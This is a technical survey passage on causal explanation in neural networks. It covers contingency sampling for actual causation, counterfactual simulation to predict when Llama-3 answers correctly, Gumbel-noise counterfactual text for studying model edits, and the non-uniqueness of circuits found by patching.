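With a limit of 180 seconds per case, the method handled causal models of up to 28 features (2.3 × 10^13 combinations). With 30 features, it finished about two thirds of the cases. In total, 68.7% of cases had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation naming a single cause would often be incomplete. Strobel and colleagues also tested the method on a model of the US food assistance programme SNAP. Ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of them were spurious according to the causal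 model.

The method explains predictions in terms of input features, not hidden units. It propagates bounds through the hidden units but never intervenes on them. To apply it to attention heads, researchers would have to choose an alternative activation for each head, and GPT-2 small has about five times as many heads as there are features in the largest causal model tested.

### Sampling contingencies

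Urbaniak and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, replaces the exhaustive search with random sampling. Their main example has the same structure as a name mover with a backup. A bank rejects all women and checks credit only for men. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing her gender alone wouldn't help, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her for that. Better credit alone wouldn't help either.

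Alice never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Holding such facts fixed never makes the loan depend on her credit, so her gender caused the rejection. SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features with Shapley values, divides the responsibility roughly equally between gender and credit.

Actual causation requires at least one contingency that reveals a dependence. Probabilistic Causal Impact instead draws candidate causes, fixed variables and alternative values at random, and averages a score over the draws. The score depends on whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its actual value and whether it changes when the candidate changes. The analyst chooses the probability of each draw, and these probabilities replace the fixed formula 1/(k + 1). Konuk's sampler also averages over alternative states, but it never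 holds a hidden unit at its actual value.

One argument for weighting the draws is that some contingencies are far-fetched. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who starts a fire by dropping a match beside a fuel pump. In a second version, the person drops the match two hundred feet away, and it ignites the tail of a squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. The dropped match is a cause under some contingency in both versions, but most people would assign less responsibility in the second. Giving unlikely contingencies a low weight produces that difference.

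Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause. An estimate from a limited number of draws can still be zero for an actual cause. Suppose there are 16 other variables, and only one of the 2^16 ways to choose which ones to hold fixed reveals the dependence. If all the choices are equally likely, 10,000 draws will miss it about 86% of the time. They acknowledge that, in the worst case, sampling takes as much computation as testing everything.

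Their benchmark was easier than this. Whenever a contingency revealed a dependence, larger contingencies that included it did too, so they lost little accuracy by trying only small ones. With a 60-minute limit, exact search failed at 17 variables. The sampling method worked up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time.

These variables are also parts of a causal model of the situation, such as gender, credit and the result of the credit check, rather than hidden units. Neural networks can serve as mechanisms inside that model, but the variables they connect receive the scores.

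Since a trained network is a causal model, researchers could in principle sample contingencies for its attention heads. They would have to choose replacement values and decide how often to fix each head's value. In the name task, holding the backups at their actual values would reveal the name movers' contribution. Samples in which the backups could respond would move the name movers' scores towards zero.

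## Predicting when a language model will be right

Urbaniak and colleagues checked their scores against a formal definition of causation. Researchers can also judge an estimate of importance by what it predicts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) put Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-weight language model, into simulated states and used the results to predict whether its answers were correct. They focused mainly on unfamiliar inputs, where a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

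*Counterfactual simulation of neural network states* assumes that a network that consistently answers one kind of question correctly has a systematic way of doing so. If researchers know which internal variable this method depends on, they can check whether the network's answer to a new question still follows from that variable. If it doesn't, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Finding the part of a layer that carries a variable

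The method starts with a high-level model, a small causal diagram of the task. For the John and Mary task, the three names determine a variable V, and V determines the output. V records whether the answer is the first or second name. Huang and colleagues took their high-level models from earlier research.

To find V inside the network, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The rows of a matrix Q are the directions that its learned rotation picks out for copying. With hidden states r(base) from one input and r(donor) from another, the patched state is

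r(new) = (I − QᵀQ) · r(base) + QᵀQ · r(donor).

Everything outside the selected directions keeps its value from the base input.

Suppose the base sentence names Mary and then John, and the answer is "Mary", the first name. The donor names Anna and then Tom, and the answer is "Tom", the second name. If the selected directions carry V, the combined run should answer "John", the second name in the base sentence. Neither original run gave that answer, so getting it would mean the swap transferred the position and not the name.

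Training adjusts Q to make the expected answers more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. Their term for the share of swaps that produce the expected answer is "interchange intervention accuracy". They also searched over layers, tokens and numbers of directions. In the name task, the best location was around layers 9–12, at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

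### Keeping V and changing everything else

Call the rest of the hidden state B, for background. If the network solves a new question in the usual way, its answer should depend on V and hardly at all on B. Counterfactual simulation tests this by keeping the value v from the question under study and taking B from k familiar inputs with known answers. The researchers run the network on each combination and average the results:

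P(Y = y | V = v) ≈ (1/k) · Σ P(Y = y | V = v, B = b(i)).

In the simplest case, the simulation's target outcome y is the answer the network gave to the question, whether or not it was correct. The researchers use the correct answers only afterwards, to check how well the average predicts whether the network was right.

One of their tasks gives examples of cities and their countries, then asks for the country of another city. Suppose the network correctly answers "Norway" for Oslo, but wrongly answers "Suriname" for Lima when both example cities are in Suriname. The table shows invented results for four draws of B.

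| Prompt that supplies B | Probability of "Norway" with V from the Oslo prompt | Probability of "Suriname" with V from the Lima prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Delhi | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lyon | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Osaka | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The model still answers "Norway" after every change of background, so the method predicts that this answer is correct. "Suriname" came from the examples, which are part of the background, and it disappears when the background changes. A second version of the score counts the draws that give the same answer, which is four out of four for "Norway" and none out of four for "Suriname". This version needs a rule for extracting the answer from the generated text.

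Because the researchers pair V and B at random, the average estimates the effect of setting V to v. It can differ from how often y occurs in ordinary runs where V equals v, since V and B are usually related. Some pairs may also form the off-distribution states that Grant and colleagues describe, which could lower the score of a correct answer.

More complex tasks need a different expected answer for each draw. In the name task, the researchers take the position from the question under study and work out which name it should select in each base sentence. They can read the position from the network's answer or directly from the question. Anyone who reads it from the question already knows the correct answer, so that method is useful for testing the theory but isn't needed for prediction in practice.

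In the price task from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the network decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The task has two variables, one for each bound. If the network answers "yes", the researchers insert its lower-bound variable into a run where only the lower-bound check fails, then do the same for the upper bound. Both swaps should turn "no" into "yes". If the network answers "no", they insert each variable into a run where the price passes both checks, and one of the swaps should turn "yes" into "no".

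### Distance from a decision boundary

Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs for every question. Value probing avoids these runs by training a linear classifier on familiar inputs to recognise the values of V from the selected directions. For a new question, the score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any value.

For a variable with two values and a single direction z, the classifier might be 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). The more likely value gets a probability of 0.98 at z = 2, but only 0.55 at z = 0.1, close to the boundary. Huang and colleagues expect low scores both near a boundary and outside the region that the known values occupy. But a linear classifier's scores can still be high outside that region. At z = 10, its confidence is almost 1, even if z never exceeds 2 on familiar inputs.

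The run can stop at the layer that holds V, and Huang and colleagues estimate that it takes about half the compute of generating the answer. But value probing checks only whether V has a clear value, not whether the network's answer agrees with it. If V clearly encoded Peru in the Lima example, value probing would give a high score and miss the error.

### Scores on familiar and shifted inputs

Besides tasks about names, prices and countries, Huang and colleagues used two tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In the other, the model had instructions not to answer questions about Harry Potter, and the user asked which book a passage came from. A correct response didn't reveal the answer.

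The researchers created shifted inputs by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the currency symbol. They deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. In the name task, for instance, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when Chinese names replaced American ones.

They compared their methods with two main baselines. The confidence score is the average log-probability of the generated tokens. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers, usually with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt as input. In every test set, half the answers were right and half were wrong. The table gives each method's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, using the best version in each row where a method had several.

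| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Probe, last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Prices | Other currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Names | Familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Names | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Countries | Familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
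| Countries | Labels in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| Countries | Examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU | Familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| MMLU | Distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter | Familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

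Counterfactual simulation had an advantage mainly when the inputs changed. Huang and colleagues report that it did best in 8 of 10 settings with shifted inputs and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar inputs, it beat both baselines only for names and countries.

In the seven shifted rows above, simulation beat the better baseline by an average of 0.08. This is a strict test of simulation because it picks the better baseline for each row after the fact. About four fifths of the total gain came from the price and name tasks, which researchers understood best.

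On the country task, simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew with the size of the shift. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score did about as well as simulation (0.933 and 0.932). When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and confidence did much worse than simulation (0.739 and 0.931).

Using larger models did not make confidence reliable on this task. With familiar inputs, the best confidence score was 0.649 on Llama-2-13b-chat, compared with 0.877 for simulation. The best confidence score was 0.898 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but Huang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run simulation on that model.

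### Whether the causal location helps

Simulation differs from a correctness probe in both its procedure and the activity it uses. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues also trained correctness probes on the activity that carries V. Moving the probe from the last token to V's location raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.806 with Chinese names and from 0.858 to 0.917 with examples from Suriname, so the choice of location helps even without simulation.

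MMLU and the Harry Potter task can't provide this evidence. In both, the best location for V was the last token of the prompt, so the two probes read from the same place and scored almost the same.

The researchers tested locations throughout the network. Many predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but few still did so on shifted ones, and swaps at those few locations also changed the answer. Locations with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally had a higher AUC, but this relationship disappeared once that accuracy approached 1. Some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right.

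*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) later found the same gap between control and correctness when language models judged whether programs were correct. Researchers tried to predict which of these verdicts were right. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the directions found by DAS beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 when the programming language changed, but much of the gain came from identifying problems on which the model was unreliable in general. For a second model, no method was clearly ahead. According to the paper, successful swaps show that the directions control the verdict, but not whether the verdict is right.

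Simulation can give a high score to a wrong answer when the network has learned a false fact. If a network has learned that Cusco, a Peruvian city, is in Bolivia, then V carries "Bolivia" and every draw gives "Bolivia". The AUC of 0.924 on familiar country questions suggests that such stable errors are fairly uncommon in this task, or that V is usually less stable when the network is wrong. The shifted inputs also favour the method, because changing irrelevant details tends to cause errors in which the answer stops depending on V.

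### From prediction to causal importance

Good predictions across thousands of questions are evidence that the activity carrying V matters for getting this kind of question right, but they don't show that V caused the answer to any one question. Suppose a prompt gives two Japanese cities as examples and then asks about Kyoto. Counterfactual simulation could show that V is enough to produce "Japan" against other backgrounds. But in the actual run, the examples might have produced "Japan" anyway, so replacing V there might change nothing. A researcher would need to test the effect of removing V in that run, and overdetermination would make the result hard to interpret, as it usually does.

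Prediction alone is even weaker evidence of causation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks that several rules could solve. They successfully used each network's attention patterns on familiar data to predict which rule it would follow on new data. But ablations showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted. Huang and colleagues have better grounds for a causal claim, because they selected V through interventions and each simulated run is another intervention. The swaps provide the evidence that V affects the answer, and the AUC adds evidence that V helps predict whether the answer is correct.

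Even when swaps succeed, it can be unclear what the directions represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports directions that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another. However, the researchers could break this representation down into the identities of the individual words. The directions had the expected effect on the output, but the network may not have computed entailment as a separate variable.

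For some practical purposes, an average over many inputs is enough. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in image models to choose between models and to monitor their performance on new data without labels. Neither task requires knowing what caused a particular prediction.

### What a researcher has to know first

Above all, the method requires a researcher to specify which variables a correct solution uses and what answer each swap should produce. This is easy for comparing prices but hard for MMLU, where questions on international law and abstract algebra share little except their format. For MMLU, the high-level model covers only the position of the chosen option, not how the network works out the answer. Huang and colleagues argue that even this partial knowledge can help, as it did when they added a distracting option. On familiar MMLU questions, though, simulation predicted correctness slightly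 less well than confidence did.

The researcher also needs enough correctly answered questions to train DAS, and directions that capture V reasonably well. DAS searches for V along straight directions, so it may work poorly if the network encodes V in a more complicated way. Unlike a correctness probe, simulation needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tries to reduce the need for donor pairs with known answers. Its method trains on a larger pool of donors and uses the model's own output probabilities as the target. Removing all correct answers from training lowered performance by only 0.9 percentage points on one model. On RAVEL, the dataset the country task comes from, the method still performed worse than DAS for every model and variable tested.

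## Counterfactual text with the sampling noise held fixed

Huang and colleagues mostly scored their simulated runs by the probability of an answer, but in ordinary use a language model usually samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Suppose a model writes that the Louvre is in Paris, and a researcher then changes a unit, runs the model again and gets "Rome". The different answer may be due to the changed unit or to the new random draw. To find out what the model would have written the first time if the unit had been changed, the researcher has to decide how to treat the randomness in sampling.

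### Pearl's ladder and the three steps

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or which things occur together. The second is intervention, or what happens on average when someone changes something. The third is counterfactual, or what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Experiments that measure average effects generally cannot answer counterfactual questions, no matter how many are run.

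Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows why with a cause and an effect that each have two values. To adapt the example, suppose a model answers "yes" half the time, and still does so after a researcher ablates a certain unit. The model has just said "yes" with the unit intact. Two hidden mechanisms would fit these facts:

- A coin decides the answer and the unit plays no part. With the unit ablated, the model would still have said "yes".
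- A coin decides whether "yes" goes with the intact unit or the ablated one. With the unit ablated, the model would have said "no".

Both mechanisms produce "yes" half the time in both conditions, so rerunning the model can't tell them apart. Anyone who knows the mechanism can answer the question in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors, here the coin, from what actually happened.
2. Action: make the change.
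3. Prediction: work out the result with the hidden factors left as they were.

An ordinary intervention skips the first step and tosses the coin again.

### Sampling as scores plus noise

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, apply these steps to text. They first separate the random part of the model from the rest with a known device, the Gumbel-max trick. At each position, every token w in the vocabulary receives its own random number G(w), and the token with the highest total wins:

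next token = the w with the largest logit(w) + G(w), where G(w) = −ln(−ln u)

and u is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this shape, each token wins exactly as often as the softmax probabilities require. Everything else in the model is a fixed computation.

A finished text doesn't reveal the noise, but it does limit what the noise could have been, because the token that appeared must have had the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise that fits the text as follows:

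1. Draw the winner's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ e^logit, with the sum over all tokens.
2. Draw each other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by its own logit, and cut off at the winner's total.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

They then alter the model and generate text again with this noise, adding fresh noise if the new text is longer than the original. An unaltered model would reproduce the original text word for word, so any difference comes from the alteration.

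In this example, the next token can be "Paris", "Rome" or "London", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model wrote "Paris". An edit then swaps the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". The table shows one set of noise values consistent with the original answer.

| Token | Original logit | Inferred noise | Original total | Logit after the edit | Total after the edit |
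|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| London | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With this noise, the edited model would have written "Rome". But noise of 1.4 for "Paris" and −0.1 for "Rome" is also consistent with the original answer, and with that noise the edited model still writes "Paris", which scores 2.4 against 1.9 for "Rome". The method therefore gives a distribution of counterfactual answers. Over all the noise consistent with the original answer, the edited model writes "Rome" with probability 0.592, "Paris" with 0.368 and "London" with 0.040. With fresh noise, it would write "Paris" with probability only 0.245.

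If the model had originally written "Rome", the edit would never have changed its answer, because it multiplied the probability of "Rome" by 2.7, more than that of any other token. Under a property called counterfactual stability, an answer can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor. The probability of "London" stayed the same while that of "Paris" fell, so the edit could change "Paris" to "London".

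### Side effects of editing and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check whether common interventions change only what they are supposed to change. These interventions act on weights or whole layers, and none of them targets a single unit:

- MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edited GPT-2 XL to move the Louvre to Rome in one version and the koala's habitat to New Zealand in another.
- Two steering methods shifted the model's activity as it ran. One aimed to make Llama-3-8B more truthful. The other made the activity for biographies of male professors resemble that for female professors.
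- Instruction tuning is further training on examples of following instructions. Here the comparison was between the original Llama-3-8B and its tuned version.

For each intervention, the original model continued the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. Hardly any of these texts would be about the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all of them unchanged. The researchers measured the edit distance (the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into its counterfactual) as a proportion of text length. MEMIT had the lowest distance, at 10–15%.

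Instruction tuning often changed the facts in the text. One original text described Ahmed Hosny as an Egyptian weightlifter, and the tuned model correctly called him a squash player. Another described Richard Joseph Grosh, an academic, as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tuned model called him a politician. Some of the difference between the original and new texts comes from generating one token at a time, since a changed word alters the input for every later word. The noise is also fixed by position, so an extra word near the start pairs each later word with the noise for the next position, which could increase the distance between the texts.

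The researchers then examined 75 texts in which GPT-2 XL placed the Louvre in Paris. With the same noise, the edited model wrote "Rome" in 54.6% of them and kept "Paris" in the rest. Other details also changed. In one text, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model already had between places and other details. The second explanation counts less against MEMIT, because a Roman founder is more plausible for a museum in Rome.

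### Other accounts of the same randomness

Gumbel noise is only one way to produce the softmax probabilities. Another is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. Ravfogel and colleagues reject this method because its counterfactual answers depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. They prove that Gumbel noise is the only option for methods that add independent noise from the same distribution to the logits of three or more tokens. But they acknowledge that other mechanisms exist, some of which also satisfy counterfactual stability.

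The table uses the Louvre example again, in which the original answer was "Paris". Every row is consistent with the model's probabilities before and after the edit.

| Account of the sampling | Paris | Rome | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 0.368 | 0.592 | 0.040 |
| Line, in the order Paris, Rome, London | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0 |
| Line, in the order Paris, London, Rome | 0.368 | 0.497 | 0.135 |
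| Fresh draw | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The choice between Gumbel noise and the line method also affects the edit distances. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, a study by Chatzi and colleagues found that Gumbel noise gave counterfactual texts closer to the originals.

Beckers objects that the Gumbel account doesn't describe how a language model really samples. Computers produce apparently random numbers with a deterministic program, which may start from something like the time of day. The literal answer to "What would the model have written for another prompt?" could then change completely if we also imagine asking at a different time. This dependence is undesirable, but the Gumbel method avoids it by replacing the sampler and assuming that the model stays the same.

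Beckers instead treats each draw as truly random, with no hidden noise behind it. In this nondeterministic causal model, every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so the observed text is evidence only about what followed the actual prompt. To find out what the model might have written after a different prompt, we run it on that prompt. This works even for commercial models whose sampler outsiders can't inspect. Beckers defends this rule for changed prompts and leaves changes inside the model to future work, so the last row of the table goes beyond Beckers's argument.

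In Beckers's view, the Gumbel method tends to produce answers close to the original. For comparing two models, shared noise can reduce the number of samples needed. But someone who wants to explain an output may be looking for a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer, and a bias towards similar answers makes such changes harder to find.

The Gumbel method also favors some outcomes over others in ways that stability doesn't require. In an example that Beckers takes from Lally and colleagues, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and a change makes them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. If the second outcome occurred before the change, the Gumbel model gives the first and third outcomes counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. A fresh draw from the new distribution gives them 0.4 and 0.6, which is equally stable, and Beckers sees nothing in the observation to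 justify the difference.

Where stability is useful, Beckers would impose it directly, by ruling out the unstable answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. But the results can then fail to average back to the changed distribution, as Gumbel counterfactuals always do. In the same example, if the original outcome was the third, it would always stay the same, because its probability rose by the largest factor. If it was one of the other two, it would change to the third 60% of the time. Averaged over the original outcomes, the third would have a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, although the changed distribution gives it only 0.6.

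Park, Yang and Icard (2026) frame the disagreement more generally in *Counterfactual spaces*. They let the modeller choose how much information the actual and imagined worlds share, from complete independence to full synchronisation. Beckers's fresh draw makes the randomness in the two worlds independent, while Ravfogel and colleagues keep all the noise the same. Park and colleagues also reject the ladder, because people can ask counterfactual questions without imagining an intervention. For example, asking whether a student who failed an exam would have passed if we had seen them attend the revision class is different from asking whether they would have passed if someone had forced them to attend.

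### Whether patching already answers the question

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues argued that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher replaces the layer 5 activation with the one from "The Colosseum is in". They say standard activation patching performs the action step but lacks the causal model needed for abduction and prediction. Abduction would have to identify what else in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris".

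In an ordinary forward pass, however, the prompt and the weights determine every activation and logit, and the researcher has both, so abduction is trivial. The patch is the action, and recomputing the later layers is the prediction. If the patched run ranks "Rome" first, the experiment fully supports the single-case counterfactual that the model would have ranked "Rome" first on that prompt with that activation.

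Ravfogel and colleagues' framework is consistent with this, since it confines all the randomness to the choice of token. Beckers also notes that computing the probabilities is deterministic, and that everyone accepts a rerun as the answer when the sampling temperature is zero. At that setting, the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, at least approximately. Joshi and colleagues list when patching coincides with a counterfactual as an open question. The two coincide, for example, when a fixed prompt is scored by its logits.

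Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of interpretability papers can't settle how often claims are too strong, because its coding rules treat words such as "encodes" and "computes" as counterfactual even if the paper qualifies them elsewhere. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional wording, the share of claims that seemed too strong fell from 53.5% to 47.0%. A language model did the main annotation, and seven models agreed only moderately about the level of each claim (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers say the study measures how readers might interpret the wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

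Their criticism is stronger when a researcher uses a head's average effect to explain one case, because that effect can vary between prompts. Running the patch on the prompt being explained would measure the effect there, but it wouldn't show whether the head caused the answer. A backup head may have responded to the patch, and the researcher has to decide whether to hold the backup head's output fixed.

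When a model samples text at random, patching gives the exact probability that each token would have had at the next position, but not which token would have been drawn. A researcher can therefore report the change in probabilities without assuming how the noise selects a token. This is harder for a whole paragraph, because each position's probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, and the number of possible texts grows with every token.

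## Different sets of units with equal scores in a toy network

Even when a patch gives an exact result for one prompt, another set of units might have passed the same test. Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, such as the name circuit in GPT-2 small, but large networks have too many candidate circuits to compare them all. *Which Circuit is it?* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, uses toy networks, some small enough to list every possible subcircuit.

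### Four scores for one set of units

The network in the series has tanh units, and the posts score its subcircuits on four ideal inputs. A number identifies which units a subcircuit keeps. Subcircuits with the same units can differ in which connections they keep.

*How far can observation take us*, the second post, reports that comparing inputs and outputs didn't separate the best candidates, even for inputs well beyond the training data. Overwriting single units with ordinary values then gave set 34 a slight lead over set 44.

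*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats the whole candidate set as one block and the rest of the network as another. It takes activations from two runs, the actual run and a donor run with a different output, and defines four scores by what it copies from one to the other:

| Score | Starting run | What is copied in | The set scores well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Donor | The set's actual activations | The actual output returns |
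| Necessity | Actual | The set's donor activations | The actual output disappears |
| Completeness | Donor | The rest's actual activations | The actual output stays absent |
| Independence | Actual | The rest's donor activations | The actual output remains |

Sufficiency and necessity are the restoration and removal tests, respectively, applied to a whole set of units. Several sets had perfect scores on both. Set 34 alone scored highest on completeness and independence.

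Sufficiency and independence both combine the set's actual activations with donor activations elsewhere, and necessity and completeness both do the reverse. The two scores in each pair can still differ, because the network recomputes any unit that the researcher hasn't overwritten. Suppose unit A copies the input, unit C copies A, and the output copies C. The input is 1 in the actual run and 0 in the donor run.

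| Set | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring A in the donor run also restores C, so A alone looks sufficient. But restoring only C brings back the output too, so the set containing only A isn't complete. Checking for completeness and independence shows that each single-unit set leaves out a step of the chain.

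However, these two scores don't penalise unnecessary units. If we add an idle unit to the set of A and C, all four scores stay at 1, and the whole network always gets the maximum score. A researcher therefore also needs to prefer small sets.

The post then compared versions of set 34 that had the same units but different connections, and they all had the same four scores. We would expect this if the patches overwrite whole units, because every version then gets the same patches. The post suggests telling the versions apart by studying the network's weights instead of its activations.

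This is one toy network, and the series is not peer-reviewed. A conference paper had already found the same problem on a larger scale.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logical function

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed all the candidate explanations. One network learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

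The researchers also counted interpretations, which assign a logical operation to each part of a circuit. One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that is active whenever at least one input is true computes "or" if we read activity as true, and "neither" if we read it as false. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Searching the network for a proposed algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map candidate algorithms onto the XOR network's internal activity. A second example had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and a network trained on images of handwritten digits had 3,209 circuits. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network.

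*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that many incompatible circuits remain even if we exclude any trivial variants that differ by a superfluous connection and keep only the minimal circuits.

The later paper shows why with a small example of overdetermination. Units A and B both copy an input x, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. If we set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B} tied, and since A and B are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

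We can break the tie with a different intervention, setting A to 1 when x is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0 because it doesn't contain A. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} matches the network on every test. Adding tests can never increase the number of candidates that match the network perfectly, and it may reduce it. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

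### How far circuits change with the prompts

Researchers can test a small logic network on every possible input. For language models, they have to estimate each unit's importance from a sample of prompts, which adds another source of disagreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much disagreement sampling adds in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. A typical connection's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

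An average can still be useful despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit search ranks thousands of connections and keeps only those above a cut-off, so small errors can move many connections across it.

To compare the resulting circuits, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

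Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an index of 14/26 ≈ 0.54. The researchers created new prompt sets in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased the old ones. They used each set to search for a circuit with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs. The table gives the average index between pairs of circuits.

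| Model and task | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Across all the models and tasks tested, the averages were 0.561 for resampling, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. The paraphrase average excludes a subject–verb agreement task, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

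Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections are sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more stable. Resampled sets also contain fewer distinct prompts, which may contribute to the difference.

Many of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model poorly. On the name task, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with Llama-3.2-1B's answer on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts. If two circuits both fail to reproduce the model, there is little reason to expect them to match. The results for GPT-2 small are stronger evidence of instability, because its resampled circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of inputs, yet their average index was still 0.67.

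### Changing the donor and the settings

Méloux and colleagues also changed the search settings while keeping the prompts fixed. These are three of the circuits they found for the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

| Replacement value | How scores are combined over prompts | Connections | Disagreement with the model | Jaccard index with the first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Sum | 28 | 19% | 1 |
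| Donor input | Sum | 16 | 20% | 0.571 |
| Donor input | Median | 10 | 20% | 0.086 |

All three circuits reproduce the model about equally well, so we can't use this score to choose among them. The first circuit has 28 connections and the second has 16. Their Jaccard index of 0.571 means they share 16 connections, so the first contains all of the second. The third circuit shares only three connections with the first. The Jaccard index can therefore be low because one circuit is a subset of the other, or because the two are largely different.

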